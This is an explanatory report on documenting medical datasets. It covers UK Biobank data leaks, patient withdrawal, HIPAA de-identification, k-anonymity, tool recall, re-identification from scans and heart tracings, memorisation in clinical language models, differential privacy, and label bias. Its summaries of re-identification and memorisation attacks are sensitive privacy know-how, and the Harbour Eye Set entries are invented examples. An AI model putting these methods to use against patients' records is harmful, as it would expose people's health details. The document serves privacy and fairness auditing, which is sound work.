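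In March 2026, The Guardian reported that some researchers had repeatedly put UK Biobank participants' data on the public internet. UK Biobank confirmed that this had sometimes happened by accident, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. With one volunteer's agreement, a reporter found the volunteer's hospital records using their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. Many of the files were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices.

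In a second incident, in April, someone offered data on about 500,000 participants for sale online in China, according to *UK Biobank data breach exposes half a million records* (Salmon, 2026). *Nearly 200 Biobank data incidents raise concern*, a page on the legal-claims website Join the Claim, reports that the technology minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that the listings had been removed and that there was no evidence that anyone had bought the data. But he acknowledged that nobody could guarantee that participants were unidentifiable.

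According to the website AcademicJobs, UK Biobank's safeguards included contracts that forbid outside sharing, compulsory security training and automatic searches of GitHub. Researchers now analyse the data on a cloud platform that prevents downloads, and UK Biobank planned automatic checks to block exports. In a message on its web page *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset*, UK Biobank says researchers unintentionally added the de-identified data to GitHub. medConfidential complained in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that some data remained public months after UK Biobank first heard of the problem.

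A datasheet's terms-of-use field would not have prevented these failures of control. UK Biobank could have truthfully written there that its contracts ban sharing, but a researcher can understand that ban and still upload a folder of code without noticing the patient file inside it. Preventing downloads addresses that mistake directly, whereas a better datasheet would at most remind the researcher to check.

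None of the four main templates includes a breach history, which might have exposed the pattern sooner. A public count of takedown notices, updated every few months, would have shown volunteers and funders that the ban was not working. The breach history should give dates, the number of people affected and the type of data, but not the location of files still online, since that would help people find them.

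The BMJ Group editorial also recalls earlier controversies. In 2024, a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have UK Biobank data. If the claim was true, either someone passed on the data or the team obtained access for a purpose that volunteers would probably not have supported. In 2025, intelligence officials expressed concern after one in five successful applications came from China. UK Biobank had approved those applications, so the issue was whether volunteers understood who might receive their data. The editorial cites academics who argue that the consent documents and leaflets left volunteers unaware of such risks. Unlike a ban on sharing, a list of recipients by country and type of organisation would give volunteers information they could use to judge the risks for themselves and act.

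### What can be done for a patient who withdraws

All three cases end with data or a model already in use. A patient who objects at that point can usually stop future uses, but reversing past ones is much harder. medConfidential's *Collecting GP data* (2021) warned that patients who opted out of a planned national collection of GP records after uploads began would block further sharing, but that the health service did not intend to delete the lifelong histories it had already extracted.

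Promises to delete data can also be too broad. In June 2025, NHS England's advisory group reviewed a patient form that said personal data "will be deleted within 8 years of receipt into our systems". The group suggested changing the wording because data that NHS England had already passed to others might not be deleted. The statement may have been true of NHS England's own systems, but a patient would probably have taken it to cover every copy.

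What a curator can do depends on where the data are.

| Where the data are | What the curator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | Remove the record | The patient's ordinary care record |
| In a secure environment | Remove the record from the next version, or at once | Published results that used it |
| On users' own computers | Ask every user to delete the record | Copies that users keep or overlook |
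| On a public website | Demand that the site remove the file | Copies that strangers have downloaded |
| In a trained model | Stop using the model, or retrain it without the record | Earlier versions and their predictions |

To act on a patient's objection, the curator must first find the patient's record. The hospital can do this if it has kept the key that links each code to a patient, but if it has destroyed the key to protect privacy, it may be unable to act on a valid objection. Stronger de-identification can therefore weaken the right to withdraw, and it can also remove the legal basis for a request. The commissioner found that the scans I-MED shared were no longer personal information, so patients could not rely on the Privacy Act to have them removed from Annalise.ai's copy.

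Removing a record from a trained model is harder still, because each record slightly changes a very large number of internal values that millions of other records also change. Deleting the record from the training data does not undo those changes. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the patient's record, which would be very expensive for a model as large as Foresight. Developers can instead collect objections and apply them all when they train the next version. Researchers are also working on "machine unlearning", which adjusts an existing model to behave as though it had never been trained on the record, but proving that no trace remains is difficult.

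One person's data among 57 million will usually make little difference to a model's predictions. The greater worry is that the model might partly reproduce someone's unusual history. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by the Science Media Centre, called protecting privacy in such models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and argued that the models should stay under strict NHS control. This would also help with withdrawal, because NHS England could switch off a model that exists only in its secure environment, while a company that has sold a product to hundreds of hospitals would have to replace every copy.

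A model can be retrained only while someone still has the training data. At its June meeting, NHS England's advisory group warned that the data used to train models in the COVID-19 programme would not be readily available after the programme ended. The group was concerned about whether other researchers could repeat the work, but the same problem would prevent anyone from retraining a model without the data of a patient who had withdrawn.

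A patient may also have given conflicting instructions. NHS England (2026) describes new rules under which the GP records collected for COVID-19 can also go to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent. If a participant has a Type 1 objection on file with her GP, NHS England follows the objection and does not collect her records, even though she agreed to share them with the study. This cautious rule respects her refusal, but she may have registered it years earlier and forgotten. The study's documentation should explain which choice takes priority, so that she can change the one she no longer wants.

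The datasheet and Healthsheet ask how patients can revoke consent, but not what happens to existing copies or models. For the Harbour Eye Set, the invented collection of retinal photographs, an entry that covered them might read:

> *This example is invented.* Patients can object at any time by writing to the data custodian. We remove their photographs from our copy within 30 days and from the next release. We ask all 212 registered users to delete them, and 140 replied to our last request. Two companies have trained models on version 1. Our licence does not require them to retrain, and we cannot remove a photograph's influence from their models.

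A patient who read this after the release would learn that objecting could achieve only part of what she wanted. The best time to show it to her is before the first download, when removing her photographs from the collection would still keep them out of every copy and model.

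## Tests of whether reported privacy measures protect patients

Once copies of a dataset and models trained on it are in use, a patient who objects can do little, so patients' protection depends mostly on what the curator did before release. Curators often document this only by writing that the data "were de-identified", which means different things in different places. In the UK and the EU, de-identified records remain personal data (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*). In the United States, the phrase usually means that a hospital followed one of HIPAA's two de-identification methods and that HIPAA's privacy rule no longer applies to the data.

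### The two HIPAA routes

Under Safe Harbor, the more common route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique characteristic or code. It reduces dates to the year and records ages over 89 as "90 or older". It may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if that area has more than 20,000 people. In its guidance on the two routes, HHS, the US health department, cites estimates that more than half of US residents have a unique combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, but only about 0.04% have a unique combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code.

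The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify someone. If it knows that a record gives a patient's occupation as former president of the state university, it fails this condition. But knowing of published studies on re-identification does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor even if no one has tried to re-identify a patient.

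The second route, expert determination, does require an assessment. A qualified expert considers who will receive the data and what other information those people could reasonably obtain, then documents why the risk of identification is "very small". HHS sets no number for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts give their finding an expiry date because technology and outside data change. The hospital must show the analysis to HHS on request but need not show it to data users.

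HHS states that the risk is "not zero" under either route, and neither requires the hospital to have recipients sign an agreement. A reader therefore needs to know which route the curator took. For an expert determination, the reader also needs the date, any expiry date and the recipients the expert considered, because a finding that covers ten university researchers may not hold for data posted publicly online.

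Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same offset, as in MIMIC-IV, preserves the gaps between events, which giving only the year would hide. Someone who knows the exact gaps between a colleague's three operations could still search for that pattern, although HHS points out that few people have access to another source with such details. The documentation should state whether each patient has a separate offset. If all patients share one, anyone who knows a single true date can work out the offset and recover every patient's dates.

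### How many patients look alike

Age, sex and home area are indirect identifiers, which may identify a person when combined. Records with the same values for all the indirect identifiers form a group. A dataset is k-anonymous if every group contains at least k records. In this invented table, k is 3.

| Age | Sex | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Female | North | Asthma |
| 40–49 | Female | North | Diabetes |
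| 40–49 | Female | North | Migraine |
| 60–69 | Male | South | HIV |
| 60–69 | Male | South | HIV |
| 60–69 | Male | South | HIV |

Suppose someone knows that his neighbour, a 44-year-old woman from the north of the city, is in the table. Three rows match her, so his chance of picking the right one is 1/3, or 1/k if k rows match. If the neighbour is instead a 63-year-old man from the south, three rows also match and the chance is the same. But all three of those rows list HIV, so the man's diagnosis is certain whichever row is his.

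To prevent this, a curator can require several different diagnoses in every group. The curator should also count patients instead of rows. If the first three rows came from three visits by one woman, k would appear to be 3, but she would be alone in her group.

HHS sets no minimum for k, and many published datasets would not meet even a low one. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, examined 70 trial datasets whose holders considered them anonymised or de-identified. Seven still contained direct identifiers, such as birth dates or initials. Of the other 63, 56 had at least one participant with a unique combination of details. In one trial, all 240 participants had unique combinations. Grouping age, height and weight into bands of 20 units reduced the number of distinct combinations from 240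 to 52, but at least one participant's combination was still unique.

A patient can be unique in a dataset without being identified. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer that sees a row for a woman born in 1963 with a certain blood sugar result. The insurer cannot tell whose result it is unless it learns from another source which of its customers took part in the study. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise warn that high risk scores do not necessarily mean a real threat, because the threat also depends on an attacker's motives and resources.

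The study also checked the datasets' documentation. Only 13 of the 70 datasets came with an explanation of how the curators had anonymised them, and none of those 13 was open to everyone. Users of the datasets that anyone could download therefore had to work out for themselves what protection the data had.

### What a recall figure leaves in the notes

Free text needs a different measure, because a name can appear anywhere. Recall is the share of identifiers that a de-identification tool finds. Ford and colleagues put the best tools at 0.97 to 0.99. If the notes contain one million identifiers, a recall of 0.99 leaves about 10,000 in the released text, and 0.97 leaves about 30,000. Most of these would not identify anyone alone, since a name like "James" fits many patients. People do not necessarily do better than software. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes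 Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a study in which 14 clinicians removed identifiers by hand, with recalls from 0.63 to 0.94.

A recall figure holds only for notes like those in the test. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found 39% of the names in nursing notes from a source it had not trained on. Older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A curator who quotes the developer's figure without checking a sample of the hospital's own notes may therefore greatly overstate the tool's recall.

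Reported recall can also be too high, because developers usually measure it against only the identifiers that human readers have marked. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that both the tools and the readers miss some identifiers. If readers mark 950 of 1,000 identifiers, and a tool removes 99% of those but none of the other 50, its reported recall is 99% but its true recall is about 94%.

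The text that replaces identifiers also affects how easily a reader can spot names the software missed. MIMIC-IV uses underscores, which make a missed name easy to see. Other curators insert invented names, which hide any real ones that remain. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which even clinicians looking at their own data found it nearly impossible to pick out the real identifiers.

Even if a tool found and removed every identifier, the medical details left in a note could still identify a patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what the remaining text reveals, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. After a standard tool had removed the identifiers, they trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient or note, such as sex, borough and type of insurance. The model guessed sex correctly more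 than 99.7% of the time.

The researchers then searched a list of the hospital's patients for those who matched the guesses and picked one at random. This found the right person for at most 0.34% of notes, about 37 times the highest rate from guessing the most common values. The attack requires the complete patient list, which few outsiders could get. The 0.34% is also the best result from a search over many settings, and an attacker would not know which of several hundred guesses was correct. However, Jiang and colleagues argue that real attackers could narrow the choice with social media. Their model had only 110 million parameters and dates from 2018, so a current one might well do better.

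### Scans and heart tracings

A head scan records the face as well as the brain, and software can reconstruct the face and compare it with photographs. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* gives accuracies from earlier tests of up to 98% for MRI, 78% to 83% for CT and 42% for PET. The 98% result came from a commercial Microsoft service to which the company has since restricted access, according to Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*. The tests matched scans against a small pool of known people, which *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* describes as notably easier than searching the whole world for the owner of one scan. Workshop participants also discussed whether a head scan counts as an image comparable to a full-face photograph, which Safe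 Harbor would require a hospital to remove.

Defacing software removes the face from a scan or replaces it with an average one. *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* reports that a large Alzheimer's study compared four defacing tools on 183 scans of 61 people. All four had only small effects on brain measurements, and the study adopted the one that did not alter the brain in any image.

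Defacing a scan leaves the brain visible, and brains also differ from person to person. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a test of four defacing methods in which researchers still matched 66% to 73% of people by features of the brain. Such matching links two scans of the same person, so it reveals a name only if the attacker already knows who one of the scans belongs to.

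Heart tracings can be matched in the same way. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* tested whether software could find a known person's tracing in an anonymised collection. The software succeeded in 96.3% of cases among 100 tracings, 87.5% among 1,000 and 40.0% among 20,000, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the size of the collection. A k based on age and sex does not measure this risk, because the tracing itself can identify the patient.

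### What a trained model can reveal

A curator may keep the records private and release only a model trained on them, but the model can still memorise some of its training data. Testing for this is difficult because a good model also makes accurate predictions about people whose records were not in that data.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained on the de-identified codes in MIMIC-IV, such as diagnoses and laboratory tests. The model did not flag a sensitive diagnosis for any patient when given only demographic details such as age and sex. When given the first 50 codes of a record, with any direct reference to the condition removed, it correctly flagged about 11% of the patients with a mental health condition and 2% of those with an infectious disease.

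Some of these results were ordinary medical inference. The model predicted HIV when one record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. Another patient's record showed only a history of falls and a short emergency visit, but the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The researchers marked that case for further investigation because little in the record explained the prediction.

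The risk was much higher in a study of identifiable notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, under a consent waiver. They scored its disclosures by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with a diagnosis above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The average across six sensitive diagnoses was 0.53 when the model was given only facts that an acquaintance might know. It rose to 0.74 when the model was given details of the patient's latest appointment, which a relative or billing clerk might see. With those details, the score was 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion.

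To distinguish memorisation from inference, the team compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the training data. With public facts alone, the two groups' scores did not differ. With appointment details, the average score was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, so the model had memorised something about them.

When given appointment details, the study's model copied text from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs, but 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. The AUROC figures cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for HIV was about a third of them. Ronaghi and colleagues acknowledge that training on identifiable notes may overstate the risk for de-identified ones.

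In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that models leaked identifiers themselves. After further training on 10,000 hospital records, the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information from those records. The team also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships.

These results give dataset curators reason to report whether they removed identifiers before anyone trained a model, and how much text clinicians had copied from one note to the next. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the revealing passages specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes.

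*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could call a hospital's Safe Harbor status into question, because the hospital might then have actual knowledge of the risk. It is unclear how the actual-knowledge condition applies to models.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

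Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about one person. It is a property of a procedure, such as counting patients or training a model. A procedure M has this property, at a level called epsilon (ε), if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results. In words, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The table shows what this means for an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a particular patient is in the data.

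| Epsilon | Largest factor | How sure the attacker can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The protection comes from random noise. If a hospital publishes its number of HIV patients, the usual method adds an average error of 1/ε, which is one patient at an epsilon of 1 and ten patients at 0.1. When training a model, the developer limits the influence of each example and adds noise at every step. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) compares ways of applying differential privacy to free text.

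A claim of differential privacy means almost nothing without its epsilon, since a guarantee with an epsilon of 10 rules out very little. The documentation must also state what counts as one person's data. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had 14 notes each on average. If a guarantee covers single notes at an epsilon of 1, the limit for a patient with 14 notes is an epsilon of 14. The maximum factor by which including that patient's data can change the probability of a result then grows from 2.7 to about 1.2 million. Many developers use a looser version of differential privacy with a second number, delta, which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. They should report delta too.

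Even a small epsilon does not prevent someone from inferring facts about a person from findings that apply to people in general. If a study finds that a drug damages the liver, an employer who knows that an employee takes the drug learns about her risk whether or not she took part in the study.

### Is tested de-identification enough?

Ford and colleagues argue that it is, if the data also stay in a secure data environment. They compare this environment to a reference library because approved researchers use the data there instead of taking copies away. The custodian checks the researchers and their projects, controls which files enter and leave, and can withdraw access. For text with invented replacement names, they multiply three probabilities: that the tool misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker gets access at all. The first is 0.01 to 0.03,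 and they put the other two near zero.

The historical record offers some evidence that privacy measures protect patients. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) collected the known attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. Summarising such work, Ford and colleagues report that only six attacks concerned health data, and only one of those was on data de-identified to a recognised standard, where it succeeded for 0.013% of records. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* describes later modelling by Xia and colleagues, who found significantly lower risks when they accounted for an attacker's abilities and whether participants had revealed their participation. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient harmed through MIMIC-III. Excessive caution has drawbacks too, and one patient representative called the failure to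 use free text an "atrocious waste".

Jiang and colleagues hold that the problem is built into the data, because the details of a patient's illness and life that make a note useful to researchers also connect it to that patient. In their experiment, a model could predict a patient's borough better than chance from the diagnosis alone. They argue that removing a fixed list of identifiers cannot break such connections and that better models will detect more of them. They also object to judging a small percentage in isolation, estimating that a rate of 0.34% would mean about 170 people in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV.

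The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different situations. Ford and colleagues defend the use of text that never leaves a controlled system, while Jiang and colleagues criticise a rule that lets hospitals share or sell scrubbed notes without further conditions. The case for low risk is strong inside a well-run secure environment, where an attacker cannot easily bring in the patient list that the New York experiment assumed. It is much weaker for downloaded files, because the curator cannot take them back and they remain exposed to any later improvement in software or leak of outside data.

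Neither side's numbers are enough to establish whether the privacy measures protect patients. The three-part calculation covers missed identifiers, but not the risk that a patient could be recognised from an unusual history. Ford and colleagues say nobody can quantify that risk for free text. The absence of known harm is also weak evidence, because patients may never find out that an insurer or relative has identified them.

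Rodriguez and colleagues waited an average of 270 days for access to controlled datasets, compared with eight days for open ones. The controlled datasets also contained more identifiers, with an average of 5.1 compared with 3.0, so they may be riskier if a copy is leaked.

### Why storage needs its own entry

None of these tests covers the systems where the hospital stores the original records. Ford and colleagues cite a study that counted more than 90 million leaked or hacked US health records between 2019 and 2021. Most had been stored on health-care organisations' internal servers or were exposed through email. Tonekaboni and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that sensitive data are often easier to obtain through an ordinary breach than by extracting them from a model.

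De-identifying the released copy does not protect the original records or the key that links each code to a name. HIPAA lets a hospital keep such a key but treats disclosing it as disclosing protected health information. Storage also affects the risk calculation for the released data. If a user's copy ends up on a public website, as happened with UK Biobank data, the probability that an attacker gains access is no longer near zero. The main templates have no dedicated question on encryption, access logs or breaches, so a curator has to add one.

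Deciding how much to publish is difficult. Imanov and colleagues ask for a list of poorly de-identified notes, which would help honest users but also show attackers where to look. Ronaghi and colleagues faced a similar choice about their testing method. They released the code because developers need realistic audits, but printed no text from real patients' records.

Documentation can reasonably include test results while withholding anything that would help someone repeat an attack on particular patients. The recall, the smallest k, the value of epsilon and the date of the last test can be public. Keys, date offsets and examples of missed names should stay secret. A list of weaknesses can go only to approved users and regulators.

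### Privacy facts that let a reader judge the risk

The answers below are invented, for the Harbour Eye Set of retinal photographs. Where nobody has run a test, the entry admits it.

| Fact | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Route, date and expected recipients | Expert determination, March 2022, for registered researchers; expires March 2027 |
| Details left in | Age in ten-year bands, sex, ethnicity, year of photograph |
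| Smallest group of similar patients | 6 patients; in two groups, all have the same diagnosis |
| Identifiers missed | In a hand check of 2,000 photographs, software had removed 196 of 198 printed names |
| Matching by the image itself | Not tested |
| Differential privacy | Not used |
| Access | 212 registered users hold copies; the licence bans re-identification, but nobody inspects their computers |
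| Storage | Originals and key encrypted on separate servers; downloads logged; no known breach by November 2026 |
| Models | Two companies have trained models; nobody has tested these for memorisation |

The untested matching matters because *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* cites work in which existing medical models could retrieve retinal photographs of the same patient. An optician who holds a customer's eye photograph might be able to find her in the dataset. The phrase "all images are de-identified" would not have alerted a reader to this possibility.

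## Tests of whether reported group composition reveals bias

Age, sex and ethnicity can help identify patients, but users also need them to check a model for bias. Curators often publish them only as a table of each group's share of the data, and many papers omit even that. Such a table shows who is in the dataset, but it is much less useful for predicting how a model trained on the data will perform for each group.

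### What a share of 2.3% means in a test

The MIMIC-III Healthsheet by Rostamzadeh and colleagues lists five ethnic groups, from White (70.89%) to Asian (2.3%), but does not state whether these are percentages of patients or admissions. If they are percentages of patients, about 1,070 of the 46,520 patients are Asian, which may seem enough to test a model on.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict death in hospital and sets aside a random 20% of patients for testing. Suppose also that 10% of patients in every group die, and that the model's sensitivity, the share of those deaths it predicts, is 80%. These rates are assumptions for the example, not results from MIMIC-III. The test set then contains about 214 Asian patients, of whom 21 die. The usual approximate 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n deaths is

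margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With an estimated sensitivity of 80% (p = 0.8) and n = 21, the margin of error is 17 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 97%.

| Group | Share | Patients | In the test set | Deaths in the test set | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.89% | 32,978 | 6,596 | 660 | ±3 points |
| Other | 14.04% | 6,531 | 1,306 | 131 | ±7 points |
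| Black | 9.4% | 4,373 | 875 | 87 | ±8 points |
| Hispanic | 3.27% | 1,521 | 304 | 30 | ±14 points |
| Asian | 2.3% | 1,070 | 214 | 21 | ±17 points |

If the model's true sensitivity were 80% for White patients but only 65% for Asian patients, it would miss about seven deaths among Asian patients instead of four. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the developer might see nothing wrong. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 246 deaths among Asian patients in the test set. At the same rates, the full dataset would need roughly 12,300 Asian patients, more than eleven times as many as MIMIC-III has.

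The margin depends on the number of deaths, which the Healthsheet does not give by group. If only 5% of the Asian patients died, the test would include about 11 deaths and the margin would grow to 24 points. A count of outcomes in each group would therefore help users more than the percentages alone.

Cross-validation lets developers test on every patient in a small group. They split the data into five parts and train five models, testing each on the part left out of its training. This would raise the number of Asian deaths in the test data to about 107 and reduce the margin of error to roughly 8 points. But even a very large test can miss a bias if the data are wrong for one group.

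### The same patients with a different label

The best-documented case is an algorithm that used health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a programme with extra nursing and appointments. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

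Checking the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have suggested little bias. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, so the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally sick in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

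They then trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the figure was 26.7%. A table of the dataset's group composition would have been identical for both algorithms.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it can be counted. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

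In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could find the faulty label from a small sample. Their tool, AEquity, trains a small network to compress each group's records and estimates how many records the network needs to learn to do this well. If the estimates differ greatly between Black and White patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label has probably selected different kinds of patient from each group.

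The team used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records. With total cost as the label, the estimated number of records needed differed between the two groups by a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions, there was no clear difference. A curator could run such a check before releasing a dataset, but only if it contains more than one possible label, such as a health measure alongside costs, because the check compares labels.

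### Measurements that are less accurate for some patients

In other datasets, the error comes from the measuring device. An earlier study compared pulse oximeter readings with blood tests. Among patients whose oximeters showed oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood tests found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors.

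That study compared people by race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which staff used a handheld instrument to measure the skin tone of 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. The researchers compared 11,018 readings from five models of fingertip oximeter, which the health service had supplied for home use during the pandemic, with oxygen levels in blood samples taken at the same time.

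On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, but this small difference has a large effect near a cut-off. Home users had been told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true level was 92% or less, 62.2% of the least reliable device's readings for patients with darker skin were above 94%, compared with 26.9% for patients with lighter skin.

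Suppose a curator used that device to label whether patients had low oxygen. Of every 100 patients with dark skin whose true oxygen level was 92% or less, about 62 would be mislabeled. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss all 62, yet its measured sensitivity on data from the same device would be 100%. Adding more patients with dark skin would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too high.

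These results cannot be applied directly to MIMIC-III, because hospital monitors may perform differently and the Healthsheet does not identify the devices. They do show that an ethnicity column cannot replace a record of skin tone. Patients of the same ethnicity differ in skin tone, and in this study skin tone was measured for all 903 patients, while ethnic group was known for only 737.

An experiment on live pigs supports the explanation that pigment itself distorts the reading. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports that red light absorption changes less with oxygen level in pigmented skin, and pulse oximeters rely on that change.

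Martin and colleagues also deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would contain. Only about 31% of the patients with a known ethnic group were White. This mix made the comparison possible, but the dataset would rate poorly if judged by how closely it resembles the English population.

### One X-ray dataset, nine different gaps

Older research on chest X-rays found that a standard model more often missed disease in patients who were Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Gulamali and colleagues studied the same problem in newer models, scoring each model on each finding by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows five of the nine findings for a vision transformer, a type of image model, with 86 million parameters. The last column shows the gap after the team used a standard method to balance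 the two groups in training.

| Finding | White patients | Black patients | Gap | Gap after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.818 | 0.744 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.790 | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| Enlarged central chest | 0.695 | 0.659 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Pneumonia | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.928 | 0.930 | −0.003 | −0.004 |

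All these results come from one dataset, so the same composition table would accompany both a large gap in detecting collapsed lungs and almost no gap in detecting fluid. Balancing the groups hardly changed either gap.

To reduce the gaps, the team used AEquity to choose which group to collect more data from, and reports that this narrowed them by 29% to 96.5% with an older type of network. The 29% reduction was for consolidation, where the model became less accurate for both groups. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement, so documentation that reports a gap should also give each group's score.

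The method reduced the difference in missed findings by only a third for patients who were both Black and on Medicaid. Separate tables for race and insurance would not have shown how many patients were in both groups.

The researchers could not test the X-ray labels for bias because they lacked more reliable diagnoses to compare them with. They cite an earlier check of the "No Finding" label, in which errors did not vary significantly by race or sex but were more common in patients over 80. The MIMIC-III Healthsheet has no breakdown by age, so a user could not estimate how many MIMIC-III patients such a problem might affect.

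A model can treat groups differently even when race is left out of the data, as the cost algorithm did. A model may also be able to infer race from images. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite *Reading Race* (2021), in which AI recognised patients' racial identity in medical images. Alderman and colleagues warn that this can lead to shortcut learning, where the inferred race influences a prediction that should depend on the disease.

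Models can easily infer other characteristics. Ceccon and colleagues trained a model to tell men from women in the X-ray collection ChestXray14, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.998. A model that classified skin as light or dark from clinical photographs scored 0.895. These results do not prove that diagnostic models use this information, but a model that can infer a patient's group could learn errors that affect only that group.

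### Data bias profiles

To find out how much such errors matter, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately altered seven datasets, two of them medical: ChestXray14 and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs from two online atlases. In some runs, they removed patients from the disadvantaged group, which was women for the X-rays and people with very dark skin for the photographs. In others, they kept all the patients but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative to simulate missed diagnoses. They trained each model ten times and always tested on unaltered data.

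The table gives the average gap in sensitivity between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points.

| Change to the training data | X-rays: men and women | Photographs: lighter and very dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Whole disadvantaged group removed | 6 | 11 |
| 20% of the group's positive labels changed | 9 | 16 |
| All of the group's positive labels changed | 48 | 28 |

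Mislabelling a fifth of the sick women did more damage than removing every woman from the training data. The researchers conclude that underrepresentation in training receives too much emphasis compared with wrong labels, but they stress that this is no excuse to neglect inclusion.

Removing women from the X-rays widened the gap by a statistically significant amount, so the result does not show that group numbers are unimportant. The experiments treated each dataset's original labels as correct, although some were probably already wrong. They compared men with women in the X-rays, so they cannot show what would happen if a curator left out an ethnic group.

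The team goes further, suggesting that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The medical results only weakly support this. With 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving out patients with very dark skin narrowed the gap by 5 points, but with a standard deviation of 8. In the X-ray data, leaving out women widened the gap.

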